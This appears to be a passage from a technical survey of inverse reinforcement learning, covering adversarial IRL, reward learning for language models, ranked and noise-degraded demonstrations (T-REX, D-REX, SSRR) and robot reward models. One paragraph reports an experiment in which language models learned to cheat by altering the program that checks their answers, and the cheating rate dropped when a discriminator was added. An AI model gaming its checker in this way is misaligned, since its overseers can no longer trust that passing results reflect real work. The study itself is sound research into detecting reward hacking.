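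However, this $f$ is the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, so it rewards pressing the buttons the expert pressed. After the button swap, a machine that optimises it stays in cell 1, as with reward C. A reward network that receives only the state cannot have this problem. Fu and colleagues recovered rewards that still worked after large changes in the environment, but in simulated robotics, where the inputs were much smaller than images.

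### Why the training is unstable

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually assume a fixed reward. In adversarial IRL, the reward changes after every round, so the policy's estimates of each state's value rest partly on outdated rewards. Tucker and colleagues reduced this problem by rescaling the rewards to the same mean and spread after each round, but the rewards can still change in other ways.

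The discriminator causes a different problem. It is trained to separate the expert's data from the policy's, and it can use any difference between them, including one that has nothing to do with skill. With only a few demonstrations, it can memorise the expert's frames. It then scores everything the policy does as equally bad, so the policy gets no signal about which actions were better.

Tucker and colleagues checked for memorisation by giving the discriminator new trajectories from the same expert. They considered a misclassification rate of 50% ideal and took a higher rate as a sign of overfitting. The discriminator did overfit, but much less when its training data also included samples from many earlier versions of the policy.

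They also compressed the images for the reward network, but not for the policy. The reward network received a short list of numbers from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and reconstruct it. Ordinary autoencoders tended to lose Pong's ball, which covers only a few pixels. Their version kept the ball sharp by first assigning each pixel to one of a few types of object. On the racing game Enduro, a discriminator trained on 1,024 compressed frames overfitted less than one trained on about 16,000 raw frames.

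### The results on video games in 2018

Tucker and colleagues tested their method on two games. In Catcher, the player moves a paddle to catch falling blocks, and the best versions of the method did about as well as the expert. The larger training set for the discriminator accounted for most of the improvement, while compressing the images had no effect.

Enduro was much harder because it has curving roads, other cars and colours that change over time. The basic version of adversarial IRL scored zero, the same as random play. The improved versions scored some points, while the expert scored more than 400. They learned to accelerate and stay on the road, but not to avoid other cars.

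The expert in both games was a program trained on the true score, so human error did not cause these failures. The policy network was not the obvious bottleneck either, since reinforcement learning already beat people on about 70% of Atari games when trained on the true score. The results show that IRL was far from handling images at the time, but they come from one early attempt on two games.

### Planning only a few steps ahead

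Xu and colleagues also reduce the computation, but by planning only the next $K$ steps from the current state instead of finding the best behaviour for a whole task. Their method compares the planned steps with the expert's next $K$ steps, adjusts the reward, takes one step and plans again. To plan, it samples many possible action sequences in a simulator and gives more weight to those that do better under the current reward.

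This table shows each method's return as a fraction of the expert's, in tests without noise. One column gives results for f-IRL, another leading method of the time.

| Task | Size of the input | Receding-horizon IRL | f-IRL | Adversarial IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Hopper | 11 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Walker | 17 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
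| Ant | 111 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Car racing | 96 × 96 image | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

The receding-horizon method learned from images to stay in its lane and take sharp bends, but it drove too slowly. Adversarial IRL failed completely on the images. It also failed on Hopper, a one-legged robot with only 11 inputs, so input size alone does not explain its instability.

The number of steps planned ahead, $K$, trades learning speed against final score. On Hopper, where the expert scored about 3,200, the score soon stalled at 1,100 with $K = 5$. With $K = 20$, it reached 3,000 within a million steps of experience, while $K = 100$ needed ten times as much experience for almost the same final score.

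Xu and colleagues prove that the gap between the states the learner and the expert visit grows at most linearly with the length of the task, whereas the corresponding error for behavioural cloning can grow quadratically. But their method needs to restart the task from any state, which is rarely possible outside a simulator.

A short horizon can also distort the reward. Someone in cell 1 of the corridor walks to cell 2 to reach cell 3. A method that plans one step ahead can fit this behavior only by assigning cell 2 a higher reward than cell 1, which is wrong under reward A. Assuming the wrong discount factor has much the same effect. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that planning locally may tie the learned reward to the planner, and they had not yet tested whether the reward works with a different planner.

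### Language models and the cost of computation

Much of the work since 2025 applies IRL to language models. Here, a demonstration is an expert's answer to a question, the state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). Developers usually train models on such demonstrations with supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning for text. If a program can check the answers, they can use reinforcement learning instead, but no such program exists for an essay or a poem.

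In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) wanted to teach models to reason using only experts' final answers. This leads to another sum with too many terms to compute, because the probability of an answer is the total over every chain of reasoning that could have led to it. Their solution uses the same two terms as maximum entropy IRL, one raising the reward of expert answers and the other lowering the reward of the model's own answers.

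The reward comes from a critic that compares an expert's answer with the model's and either identifies the expert's or marks a tie. The same language model writes the answers and acts as the critic. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, a small model trained this way reached 54.4%, compared with 40.7% for fine-tuning and 57.7% for reinforcement learning with a program that checks the answers. On harder mathematics, a larger model reached 57.5%, compared with 49.3% for the best other method without a checker and 66.2% with one.

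These results depend on several measures to keep the training stable. In the mathematics test with the smallest model, the full method scored 41.3% and fine-tuning 35.7%. Cai and colleagues then removed one component at a time:

| Version of the method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for critic and policy | 39.4% |
| Critic cannot declare a tie | 38.6% |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% |
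| Critic does not reason before judging | 35.9% |
| Critic does not train on earlier answers | 35.4% |

Removing either of the last two eliminated nearly all of the advantage over fine-tuning. Ties and comparisons matter because a critic that judges single answers can only guess as the model approaches the expert's level, which makes the reward very noisy.

So the computation is now manageable, at least for models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Text is also easier to work with than robotics, because the dynamics are known (each new token is added to the end) and a model can produce as many samples as the training needs. The computation is still considerable, though. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the computation needed to alternate between reward and policy among the main limitations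 of their own adversarial method.

### Pretraining as a substitute for demonstrations

Pretrained networks reduce the need for data because they have already learned which patterns matter in text or images. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses a pretrained image network to reduce ten colour images of 84 by 84 pixels from 211,680 numbers to 512, though its method learns from preferences rather than demonstrations.

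Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, learn a reward that depends on only eight properties of an answer, including its length, its topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness that another language model assigns. With 500 demonstrations, fine-tuning produced a model that beat the original in 57.9% of decided comparisons. Training on the learned reward after fine-tuning raised this to 65.5%. With 4,000 demonstrations, the figures were 79.0% and 85.8%.

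This is strong evidence that a few hundred demonstrations can be enough when a pretrained model supplies the features, but weaker evidence that the same holds with people, because GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations and another language model judged the answers.

### The ambiguity remains

Wiliński and colleagues also tried learning the reward once and keeping it fixed. This reward gave higher scores to longer answers, and during training the average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, compared with 532 in the demonstrations. By the end, the discriminator usually rated the model's answers as more expert-like than the experts' own. The win rate fell to 58.1%, well below that of fine-tuning alone.

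Relearning the reward throughout training kept the answers at about 648 tokens. This works well for training a model, but a reward that must keep changing to stay useful does not satisfactorily describe what the expert wanted. Wiliński and colleagues describe their method as classical adversarial imitation learning applied to language models.

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with stories. When the discriminator received complete stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung up and down during training. Giving the discriminator short summaries of plot, style and tone made training steadier.

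They also trained a model to correct faulty programs. With the discriminator alone, it learned to make small changes, as human programmers do, but did not become better at fixing the faults. Combining the discriminator with tests of the program raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the changes small. The demonstrations reflected both goals, but it is easier to see how small a change is than to work out whether it is correct. Cai and colleagues' critic had the advantage here of being able to reason before judging and to see the expert's answer alongside the model's.

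Damani and colleagues also tested flawed demonstrations. Models had to solve arithmetic puzzles but could cheat by altering the program that checked their answers, and 10% of the demonstrations did so. Reinforcement learning on the checker's verdict alone led to cheating more than 96% of the time, even after fine-tuning. Adding the discriminator reduced this to 1%, because it learned to recognise cheating as typical of the model. This depended on most of the demonstrators being honest, because the discriminator would have had no basis for penalising cheating if they had usually cheated too.

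Fanconi and colleagues tried to keep the discriminator from relying on style. They counted the model's own solutions as good examples if they reached the expert's answer, and added expert solutions with deliberate errors to the bad examples. The resulting reward beat fine-tuning in 7 of 9 combinations of model and task when the best of three versions was used for each, but results varied widely between versions. On school mathematics, one model scored 85.8% when the reward rated only the end of a solution and 38.4% when it rated every token, compared with 70.1% for fine-tuning.

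The reward that Fanconi and colleagues learned also helped to locate mistakes. When they changed a number or an operation in a correct solution, the reward dropped most sharply within seven tokens of the change up to 86% of the time, compared with 56% by chance. This suggests that the reward captured something about reasoning and not just who wrote the text. But they obtained it by using the expert's final answer as an answer key, which would not work for essays or for most of what people want.

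The choice of features had a similar effect in Wiliński and colleagues' experiments. The fixed reward became usable when they decided that length should not count and removed it from the eight properties. The demonstrations were unchanged, but the fixed reward now did almost as well as the changing one, with win rates of 83.7% and 84.6% respectively.

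## How can ranked demonstrations teach a machine to beat the demonstrator?

People can often tell which of two attempts is better, even when they could not do much better themselves. Brown and colleagues based their 2019 method, *trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation* (T-REX), on such judgements. It takes a set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best, all of which may be poor.

Most earlier IRL methods look for a reward function that makes the demonstrations look nearly optimal. T-REX looks for one that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. Suppose three people each spend ten steps wandering about the corridor, and are in cell 3 for two, four and six of those steps. An observer who assumes that all three are nearly optimal will infer that they also like cells 1 and 2, where they spend much of their time. But if the observer knows that the person with six steps in cell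 3 did best and the person with two did worst, a reward for being in cell 3 explains the ranking. The best policy for that reward spends eight of the ten steps there, more than any of the demonstrators did. (This works because the demonstrators differ. A ranking contains no evidence against a mistake that all of them make equally.)

The ranking also helps the observer infer what a demonstrator wants when behaviour alone is ambiguous. The perverse demonstrator who hates cell 3 behaves just like someone who wants to be there, but would rank the three attempts in the opposite order. To rely on the ranking, the observer has to assume that people judge attempts more reliably than they carry them out. This is often plausible, and it is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary.

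### From a ranking to a reward

T-REX trains a neural network to predict a reward for each observation, such as a few frames of video. The sum of these predictions over a trajectory $\tau$ is its predicted return, $\hat R(\tau)$. The method assumes that the probability of $\tau_j$ ranking above $\tau_i$ is

$$P(\tau_i\prec\tau_j)=\frac{\exp \hat R(\tau_j)}{\exp \hat R(\tau_i)+\exp \hat R(\tau_j)}.$$

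This is the Boltzmann formula again, applied to whole trajectories instead of single actions. If the predicted returns are 2 and 1, the trajectory with 2 should rank higher with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1)=0.73$. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the actual ranking. It is 0.31 if the trajectory with 2 ranked higher, and 1.31 if it ranked lower. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss over all pairs. A reward of zero everywhere fits any set of unranked demonstrations, but it can't predict rankings because it gives both orderings of every pair a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69 per pair.

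Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, which is very little training data for a network that takes images as input. T-REX therefore cuts short snippets from the demonstrations and gives each pair of snippets the ranking of the demonstrations they came from. In most of Brown and colleagues' video game experiments, the snippets were 50 to 100 observations long, and 12 demonstrations yielded 6,000 training pairs. Some of these labels are wrong, because a low-ranked game can include stretches of good play. The snippet from the better game also never started earlier than the one from the worse game, which biased the network toward giving higher rewards later in a game. The researchers built in this assumption, which is sensible for most video games.

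Training the reward function does not require a policy. Each update uses only recorded frames and a ranking, so learning the reward is an ordinary classification problem. The learner solves a single reinforcement learning problem after the reward is finished. This avoids both the inner loop of other IRL methods and the instability of adversarial IRL. The drawback is that the reward stays fixed even if the learner later finds a way to exploit it.

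Rankings reduce reward ambiguity but do not eliminate it. For example, ranking a stay in cell 3 above stepping back and forth between cells 2 and 3 rules out the reward (−1, 0, 0), which scores them equally. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* proves that a complete ranking of policies never leaves more ambiguity than knowing the best policy, and can leave less. But no ranking of full trajectories from cell 1 of the original corridor can distinguish reward A (for being in cell 3) from reward C (a penalty for pressing "left"), because both put all these trajectories in the same order. T-REX avoids learning reward C only because its network's input does not include the demonstrator's button presses.

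### Twelve bad games of Breakout

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games. The 12 demonstrations for each game came from a reinforcement learning program at different stages of its training and were ranked by their true scores. The researchers hid the score and the number of lives from the reward network so that it could not simply read them. They then trained a policy on the learned reward for 50 million frames.

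For comparison, they ran generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) on ten demonstrations from the version of the program that produced the best game. They also repeated the T-REX experiment with rankings from crowd workers, who watched pairs of videos and picked the better player.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | GAIL | Accuracy of the crowd | T-REX, crowd's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
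| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 356 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 0.3 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.3 | 59% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 | 78% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 | 80% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 0 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 370 | 85% | 1,005 |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. GAIL did not beat the best demonstration in any game. The T-REX scores come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run would have done somewhat worse.

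A high score does not always mean that the learned reward was right. In Q*bert, the reward predicted the scores of better games poorly, yet the policy scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. It had found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstrator had done. In Pong, the learned reward favored long games without a clear winner, so the policy lost by only two points on average. The method failed completely in Hero, where the player has to find a way through a maze, blow up walls and rescue people.

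Even after a majority vote among six workers, the crowd's rankings were between 63% and 88% accurate in seven games and 59% accurate in Enduro. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games. Its score in Enduro, previously one of its greatest successes, fell to nearly zero, as might be expected with labels only slightly more accurate than chance. In a test on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, Brown and colleagues swapped neighbouring demonstrations in a correct ranking and found that T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the pairs.

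T-REX also learned from human novices' demonstrations, again using 12 per game ranked by their true scores. It beat the best novice in Q*bert (6,869 to 875), Space Invaders (1,092 to 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 to 4,210), but did worse in Ms Pacman (551 to 1,360) and Montezuma's Revenge (0 to 2,600). The last two games, like Hero, involve mazes and several competing aims. This pattern is worrying for attempts to learn human preferences in the same way, since most of what people do involves competing aims.

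If the demonstrator is learning, nobody has to rank the demonstrations by hand, because later attempts are usually better than earlier ones. Brown and colleagues tested this ranking by time on three simulated robots. With the poorest demonstrations, the robot cheetah trained by T-REX travelled 51 units using the ranking by time and 47 using the true ranking, compared with 13 in the best demonstration. Hopper travelled 11 units with the ranking by time and 15 with the true ranking, compared with 4 in the best demonstration. For Ant, a four-legged robot, a better set of demonstrations included one that covered 55 units, but T-REX covered only 7 with the true ranking and 1 with the ranking by time. The learned reward for Ant matched the true reward less closely than those for the other two robots. The demonstrator was again a program in training, and people who are practising may improve less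 steadily.

### How accurate does the reward have to be?

The theorem on beating the demonstrator in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning* makes the three informal conditions given earlier exact. Let $J^*$ be the best possible return and $J_D$ the average return of the demonstrations, both under the true reward. The learner is sure to beat the demonstrator if

$$J^*-J_D\;>\;\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

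The left side is the room for improvement. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference in any feature's discounted total between the learner's policy and an optimal one, and $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error of the learned reward in any state. Over a trajectory, the reward errors add up to at most $\|\epsilon\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$. This term is doubled because the errors can make the optimal policy look worse and the learner's policy look better.

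With $\gamma=0.99$, the last term is 200 times the reward error. If the demonstrator falls short of the best return by 10, the error must stay below 0.05 in every state, even with perfect optimisation, which at best removes only $\epsilon_\Phi$. The dithering demonstrator in the corridor, where $\gamma=0.9$, fell short by 1.54, so a learner that optimises perfectly is sure to do better if its reward is wrong by less than about 0.077 in each cell. The reward has to be more accurate when the demonstrator is closer to optimal or the task requires looking further ahead.

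This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and often much too strict. For example, adding 1 to every reward does no harm but counts as an error of 1. The condition is also impossible to check in practice, because it covers states that no demonstration reached. The theorem is more useful for showing what matters than for predicting whether a particular learner will succeed.

Another result in the paper concerns how quickly rankings narrow down the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison between two trajectories rules out every set of weights that puts them in the wrong order. A random comparison eliminates about half of the wrong candidates that remain. To remove $x$ per cent of them therefore takes

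$$k=\log_2\frac{1}{1-x/100}$$

comparisons, so seven are enough to remove 99%.

This result is weaker than it sounds. Real comparisons are not random, and of the 66 pairs from 12 demonstrations, the 11 between neighbours in the ranking imply the other 55. The rewards in the remaining 1% can also differ greatly. With 1,000 features, seven comparisons leave at least 993 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the comparisons. The result explains why a few rankings are useful, but not why T-REX generalised from so few. The structure of the network and the simplicity of the games must have contributed a lot.

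### Making bad demonstrations on purpose

Sometimes nobody is available to rank the demonstrations, or the demonstrations are too similar to rank. *Disturbance-based reward extrapolation* (D-REX), introduced in the same paper, produces its own ranking. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrator by behavioural cloning, then runs the copy many times, replacing some of its actions with random ones. It ranks the runs from least noisy (best) to most noisy (worst) and passes the ranked runs to T-REX.

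Suppose the copy of a corridor demonstrator presses "right" 80% of the time. In the long run, it spends 76% of its time in cell 3. If half of its presses are replaced by random ones, that share falls to 55%, and if all of them are replaced, it falls to 33%. The copy spends more time in cell 3 when there is less noise, so the network learns to reward being there, and the best policy for that reward stays there permanently.

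D-REX beat the best demonstration in every task except Pong, across two tasks with simulated robots and seven Atari games. The simulated cheetah's return rose from 188 to 973, and the score in Breakout from 59 to 95. In Pong, the policy lost by 9.5 points on average, although the best demonstration had won by 14. The demonstrators were again partly trained programs, and the results come from the best of three runs.

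As a control, the researchers trained a policy with a reward of 1 for every step, so it only had to keep the game going. This policy beat the best demonstration in three of the seven Atari games, and in Beam Rider it scored 5,584 against the demonstration's 2,216. Even a very crude reward is enough in Beam Rider, which may be why T-REX did so well there when the crowd misranked 37% of the pairs. D-REX scored higher than the survival policy in every game except Pong, and the difference was greatest in Enduro (248 against 0) and Seaquest (801 against 1), where a player can survive by doing nothing. So the reward D-REX learned captured more than survival, but beating the best demonstration is weaker evidence of a good reward than it seems.

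### When more noise is not worse

D-REX assumes that the demonstrator is better than random and that adding noise to a copy of the demonstrator's policy makes it steadily worse. Both assumptions fail for the corridor demonstrator who stays in cell 1 because they think the door is locked. Their copy never reaches cell 3, but a policy that presses buttons at random spends a third of its time there, so adding noise improves the copy. D-REX still ranks the run without noise highest and learns that cell 1 is the best place to be.

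Noise can also help a demonstrator who is generally competent. In several Atari games, an exact copy got stuck, for example by failing to release a new ball in Breakout, so even the least noisy runs included 2% random actions. The learned reward function also tended to give a small reward just for staying alive, and some policies stayed at the start screen to collect it. The researchers stopped this by adding runs in which the player did nothing and ranking them last, which required a little human knowledge even though the method was meant to need none.

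*Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) describes two more difficulties. Noise does little damage if it occurs at an unimportant moment, such as while a robot is standing idle. Random actions also don't cover the whole range of bad behaviour. For example, a robot cheetah that moves at random stays roughly where it is, which is better than running backwards.

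Chen and colleagues tried to produce bad behaviour in other ways, by giving the imitator fewer demonstrations, a smaller network, or a penalty that forces most of the network's weights towards zero. On the cheetah, the penalty gave a reward that correlated at 0.996 with the true one, and a policy that earned 8,022 when the best demonstration had earned 1,246. On Ant, it gave the lowest correlation of the three, 0.741, and a policy that earned 952 when the best demonstration had earned 1,559. They concluded that probably no single way of degrading behaviour suits every task. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) also warns that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex domains.

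### How much worse?

A ranking records which run was better but not by how much. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) argue in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* that this loses important information. They prove that for three runs with 0%, 50% and 100% noise, the ranking loss is lowest when the middle run's predicted return is exactly halfway between the other two. The same holds for runs with 0%, 1% and 100% noise, although the run with 1% noise should be almost as good as the one with none.

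The proof treats the three returns as numbers that the learner can set freely. A real network has to give similar rewards to similar frames, and a run with 1% noise looks much like a run without any, so the distortion is probably smaller than the theorem suggests. But when Chen and colleagues added noise to well-trained policies in ten games and robot tasks, performance usually followed an S-shaped curve rather than a straight line, and the curve's shape differed for each task.

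Their method, *self-supervised reward regression* (SSRR), estimates this curve in five steps:

1. Run adversarial IRL on the demonstrations to get a rough reward and a policy.
2. Add different amounts of noise to the policy and score each run with the rough reward.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve $\sigma(\eta)$ to the scores, where $\eta$ is the amount of noise.
4. Train a new reward so that the return of each run is as close as possible to $\sigma(\eta)$.
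5. Train a policy on the new reward.

The curve smooths out errors in the rough reward. Chen and colleagues also added noise to the policy during adversarial training, which made the rough reward more reliable on noisy runs.

| Robot | Best demonstration | D-REX | SSRR | Correlation with true reward, D-REX | Correlation with true reward, SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
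| Hopper | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 | −0.02 | 0.94 |
| Ant | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

Much of the improvement on Hopper came from better noisy runs rather than the curve. D-REX's average correlation there rose from −0.02 to 0.88 when it learned from SSRR's runs, and SSRR's fell to −0.05 when it learned from D-REX's runs. On Ant, however, using SSRR's runs lowered D-REX's correlation to 0.20. Cui and colleagues (2021) later found that the assumption that noisier runs are worse mattered most, not the particular shape of the curve.

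SSRR also worked on a real robot arm, which learned a topspin stroke in table tennis after a person guided it through five mediocre strokes. When the learned stroke succeeded, the ball returned 32% faster than in the demonstrations and accelerated downwards 14% more, a sign of stronger topspin. The robot succeeded in 75% of its attempts, compared with 20% for adversarial IRL alone.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, assume that the difference in return between two runs is proportional to the difference in noise. Their theorem supports only part of this assumption. It shows that similar policies must earn similar returns, but very different policies can also earn the same return. Perhaps for this reason, they train the network to represent runs with similar noise in similar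 ways, and combine this with the usual ranking loss, rather than training the reward to match the gaps directly. Their network also takes several steps as input at once, so the reward for one step can depend on what happened around it.

On the cheetah, this method scored 4,956 on average, against 1,991 for SSRR, 1,724 for D-REX and 1,129 for the demonstration. Without the distance term it scored only 1,898, so that term accounted for most of the gain. The method beat D-REX on all six Atari games tested, and the best demonstration on all but Pong. Li and colleagues could not get meaningful results from SSRR on Atari, probably because SSRR starts with adversarial IRL.

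Their results also show that a learned reward's correlation with the true reward can be a poor guide to how well the resulting policy performs. For the cheetah, the rewards learned by SSRR and the distance-aware method had correlations of 0.986 and 0.989, but one led to a policy that earned two and a half times as much as the other. Likewise, in the 2021 experiments on Ant, a reward with an average correlation of 0.94 led to a policy that did worse than the demonstrations. Researchers compute these correlations on a fixed collection of runs, but training leads the policy towards states with high learned reward, which those runs may not include.

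### Learning from real failures

Random actions are an easy substitute for bad behaviour, but people and robots usually fail in other ways, such as spilling half the nuts they are pouring. This matters for the general-purpose reward models that robotics researchers now build. These models take a video and an instruction, such as "pour the nuts onto the plate", and predict a reward for each frame. Many learn mainly from successful attempts, on the assumption that progress rises evenly from 0% in the first frame to 100% in the last.

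Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that good reward models need much more data on bad behaviour. They tested three models on videos of real robots, which human evaluators had scored from 0 to 100, and measured how often each model ranked two attempts at the same task in the same order as the evaluator. The models matched the evaluators' order on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, and on 52% to 62% for using tools, where guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl it had been told to avoid, and all three models kept raising the reward. One of them had trained on artificial failures made by altering successful videos, but this evidently wasn't enough to prevent the error.

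Tian and colleagues then gave one of the models, which uses GPT-5 to judge videos, examples of failure before it scored new attempts. Written descriptions of typical failures made almost no difference. Adding videos of real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. Adding frame-by-frame rewards for those videos raised it by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. But the examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the benefit may be smaller on new tasks.

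Tian and colleagues argue that a model trained only on successes has little basis for estimating how often it will mistake a failure for a success. This seems to be a good reason to collect failure data, even though a model that could estimate its own uncertainty might do without it. Collecting failures is expensive and sometimes dangerous, but much of the data would cost nothing extra, because laboratories already produce failures every day and throw them away. Cameras don't record force or touch, but the human evaluators noticed the failures in the same videos.

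### Robometer

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea behind T-REX to a far larger dataset of over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and human bodies, including many failed attempts. Measuring how much progress a failed attempt has made at each moment is hard, but ranking it below a successful one is easy. Comparisons therefore make the failures usable without further labels from people.

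Robometer starts from a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters that handles both video and text. During training it receives an instruction and two videos, and learns to predict three things: which video carries out the instruction better, how much progress the first video shows in each frame, and whether the task is complete. The pairs come from three sources:

- *Attempts of different quality.* Both videos show the same task, but one attempt got further than the other.
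- *Different tasks.* One video shows the requested task and the other shows something else, which counts as no progress however well the robot does it.
- *Rewound videos.* The model compares a successful attempt with a version that runs partly backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work.

Every video is cut to eight frames, so the model cannot use length as a sign of quality.

Liang and colleagues tested the model on 976 new videos from three institutions, with some types of robot that it had never seen. They measured how well it ordered failed, mediocre and successful attempts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Robometer scored 0.64 and the best other model 0.50. They also retrained it with parts of the method missing:

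| Training | Ordering, new robots | Ordering, simulated tasks | Progress on successful videos, new robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Progress and comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Progress, comparisons and failed attempts | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The last column is the correlation between predicted reward and time elapsed in successful videos, a common way to evaluate such models. It hardly changes between models, although they differ greatly in how well they recognise a bad attempt. Failed attempts clearly helped, but on the new robots the comparisons helped more. The pretrained model was also essential, as a smaller network without pretraining scored 0.01 on the new robots.

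Better ordering also led to better behaviour. A robot arm that completed a task 20% of the time reached 85% after at most 45 minutes of reinforcement learning with Robometer's reward, compared with 55% using the best rival reward model. On a two-stage task, Robometer's reward raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, while the rival's produced no improvement. The rival model often assigned full reward for the wrong task, such as picking up the wrong object. Each of these figures comes from only 20 trials, but the differences are large.

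Robometer can still miss rare or subtle failures, and it cannot detect a weak grip until the object visibly slips. Its training also covers only how well a robot follows instructions. If someone asks for the wrong thing, or leaves out something they care about, a robot that does exactly as it was told will still get a high reward.

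## What can imperfect demonstrators reveal without a ranking?

Ann has tea and cereal for breakfast, and Ben has coffee and toast. Both would be happiest with tea and toast. Suppose tea and toast are worth 0.5 each, coffee and cereal are worth nothing, and a breakfast is worth the average of its two items. The best breakfast is then worth 0.5, and Ann's and Ben's are worth 0.25 each. Ranking their breakfasts wouldn't help, because they are worth the same. An observer who knows roughly how far each falls short of the best breakfast can still learn a surprising amount about what Ann and Ben like.

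### From bounds to rewards

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, start with an upper bound $\epsilon_k$ on how much each demonstrator $k$ loses compared with the best policy. A reward $r$ stays in the feasible set if no demonstrator would lose more than their bound under it:

$$\mathrm{Loss}(r,d_k)=\max_{d}\; r\cdot d-r\cdot d_k\;\le\;\epsilon_k\quad\text{for every }k.$$

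Here $d_k$ is the demonstrator's occupancy measure, normalized to sum to 1, and the maximum is over the occupancy measures of all policies. Rewards are nonnegative and sum to 1, which fixes their scale. With one demonstrator and a bound of zero, this set is the feasible reward set for an optimal demonstrator.

There are far too many policies to check one by one, but linear programming can replace them with one number $v(s)$ per state. A reward is feasible if some $v$ satisfies

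$$v(s)\ge r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),\qquad(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu_0(s)\,v(s)-r\cdot d_k\le\epsilon_k$$

for every state, action and demonstrator, where $\mu_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$. The first inequality makes $v(s)$ at least as high as the best return from $s$. Everything is linear in $r$ and $v$, and each new demonstrator adds one more constraint, so the set can only shrink.

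Suppose Ann's and Ben's losses are each bounded by 0.25. Ann's breakfast alone is consistent with a reward for cereal only, but Ben would lose 0.5 under that reward, so his bound rules it out. The two bounds together still allow the exact opposite of the true reward, with coffee and cereal worth 0.5 each, because Ann and Ben would again each lose 0.25. They also allow a reward of 0.25 for every item.

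Kim and colleagues therefore add a baseline policy that they assume to be much worse than the demonstrators, and choose the feasible reward that puts the demonstrators furthest above it on average. If the baseline is coffee and cereal, the observer recovers a single reward, 0.5 for tea and 0.5 for toast, which neither demonstrator maximises. This still requires a small amount of ranking, because someone has to know that the baseline is worse than the demonstrators.

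### Two guarantees

Kim and colleagues also prove two results about the feasible set itself, before any baseline comes in. Both assume that the bounds do not exclude the true reward. They measure the error by the most that the truly optimal policy, with occupancy measure $d^*$, could lose under any reward still in the set:

$$\mathrm{Gap}=\max_{r\ \text{feasible}}\mathrm{Loss}(r,d^*).$$

According to the first result, the error is small if some mixture of the demonstrators is close to the optimal policy and has a small average bound:

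$$\mathrm{Gap}\;\le\;\min_{(d,\epsilon)}\big\{\|d-d^*\|_1+\epsilon\big\},$$

where $d$ and $\epsilon$ are weighted averages of the demonstrators' occupancy measures and bounds. Mixing helps less than one might hope. A mixture loses the weighted average of what its members lose, so it can be nearly optimal only if at least one member is.

The second result does not require any demonstrator to behave like the optimal policy. It considers every bad reward $\tilde r$, meaning one under which the optimal policy loses more than $\delta$. The error is at most $\delta$ if, for each of these, there is a demonstrator $k$ and a reward $r'$ that makes $d^*$ optimal, such that

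$$(\tilde r-r')\cdot(d^*-d_k)\ge 0\quad\text{and}\quad\epsilon_k-\delta\le\mathrm{Loss}(r',d_k)\le\epsilon_k.$$

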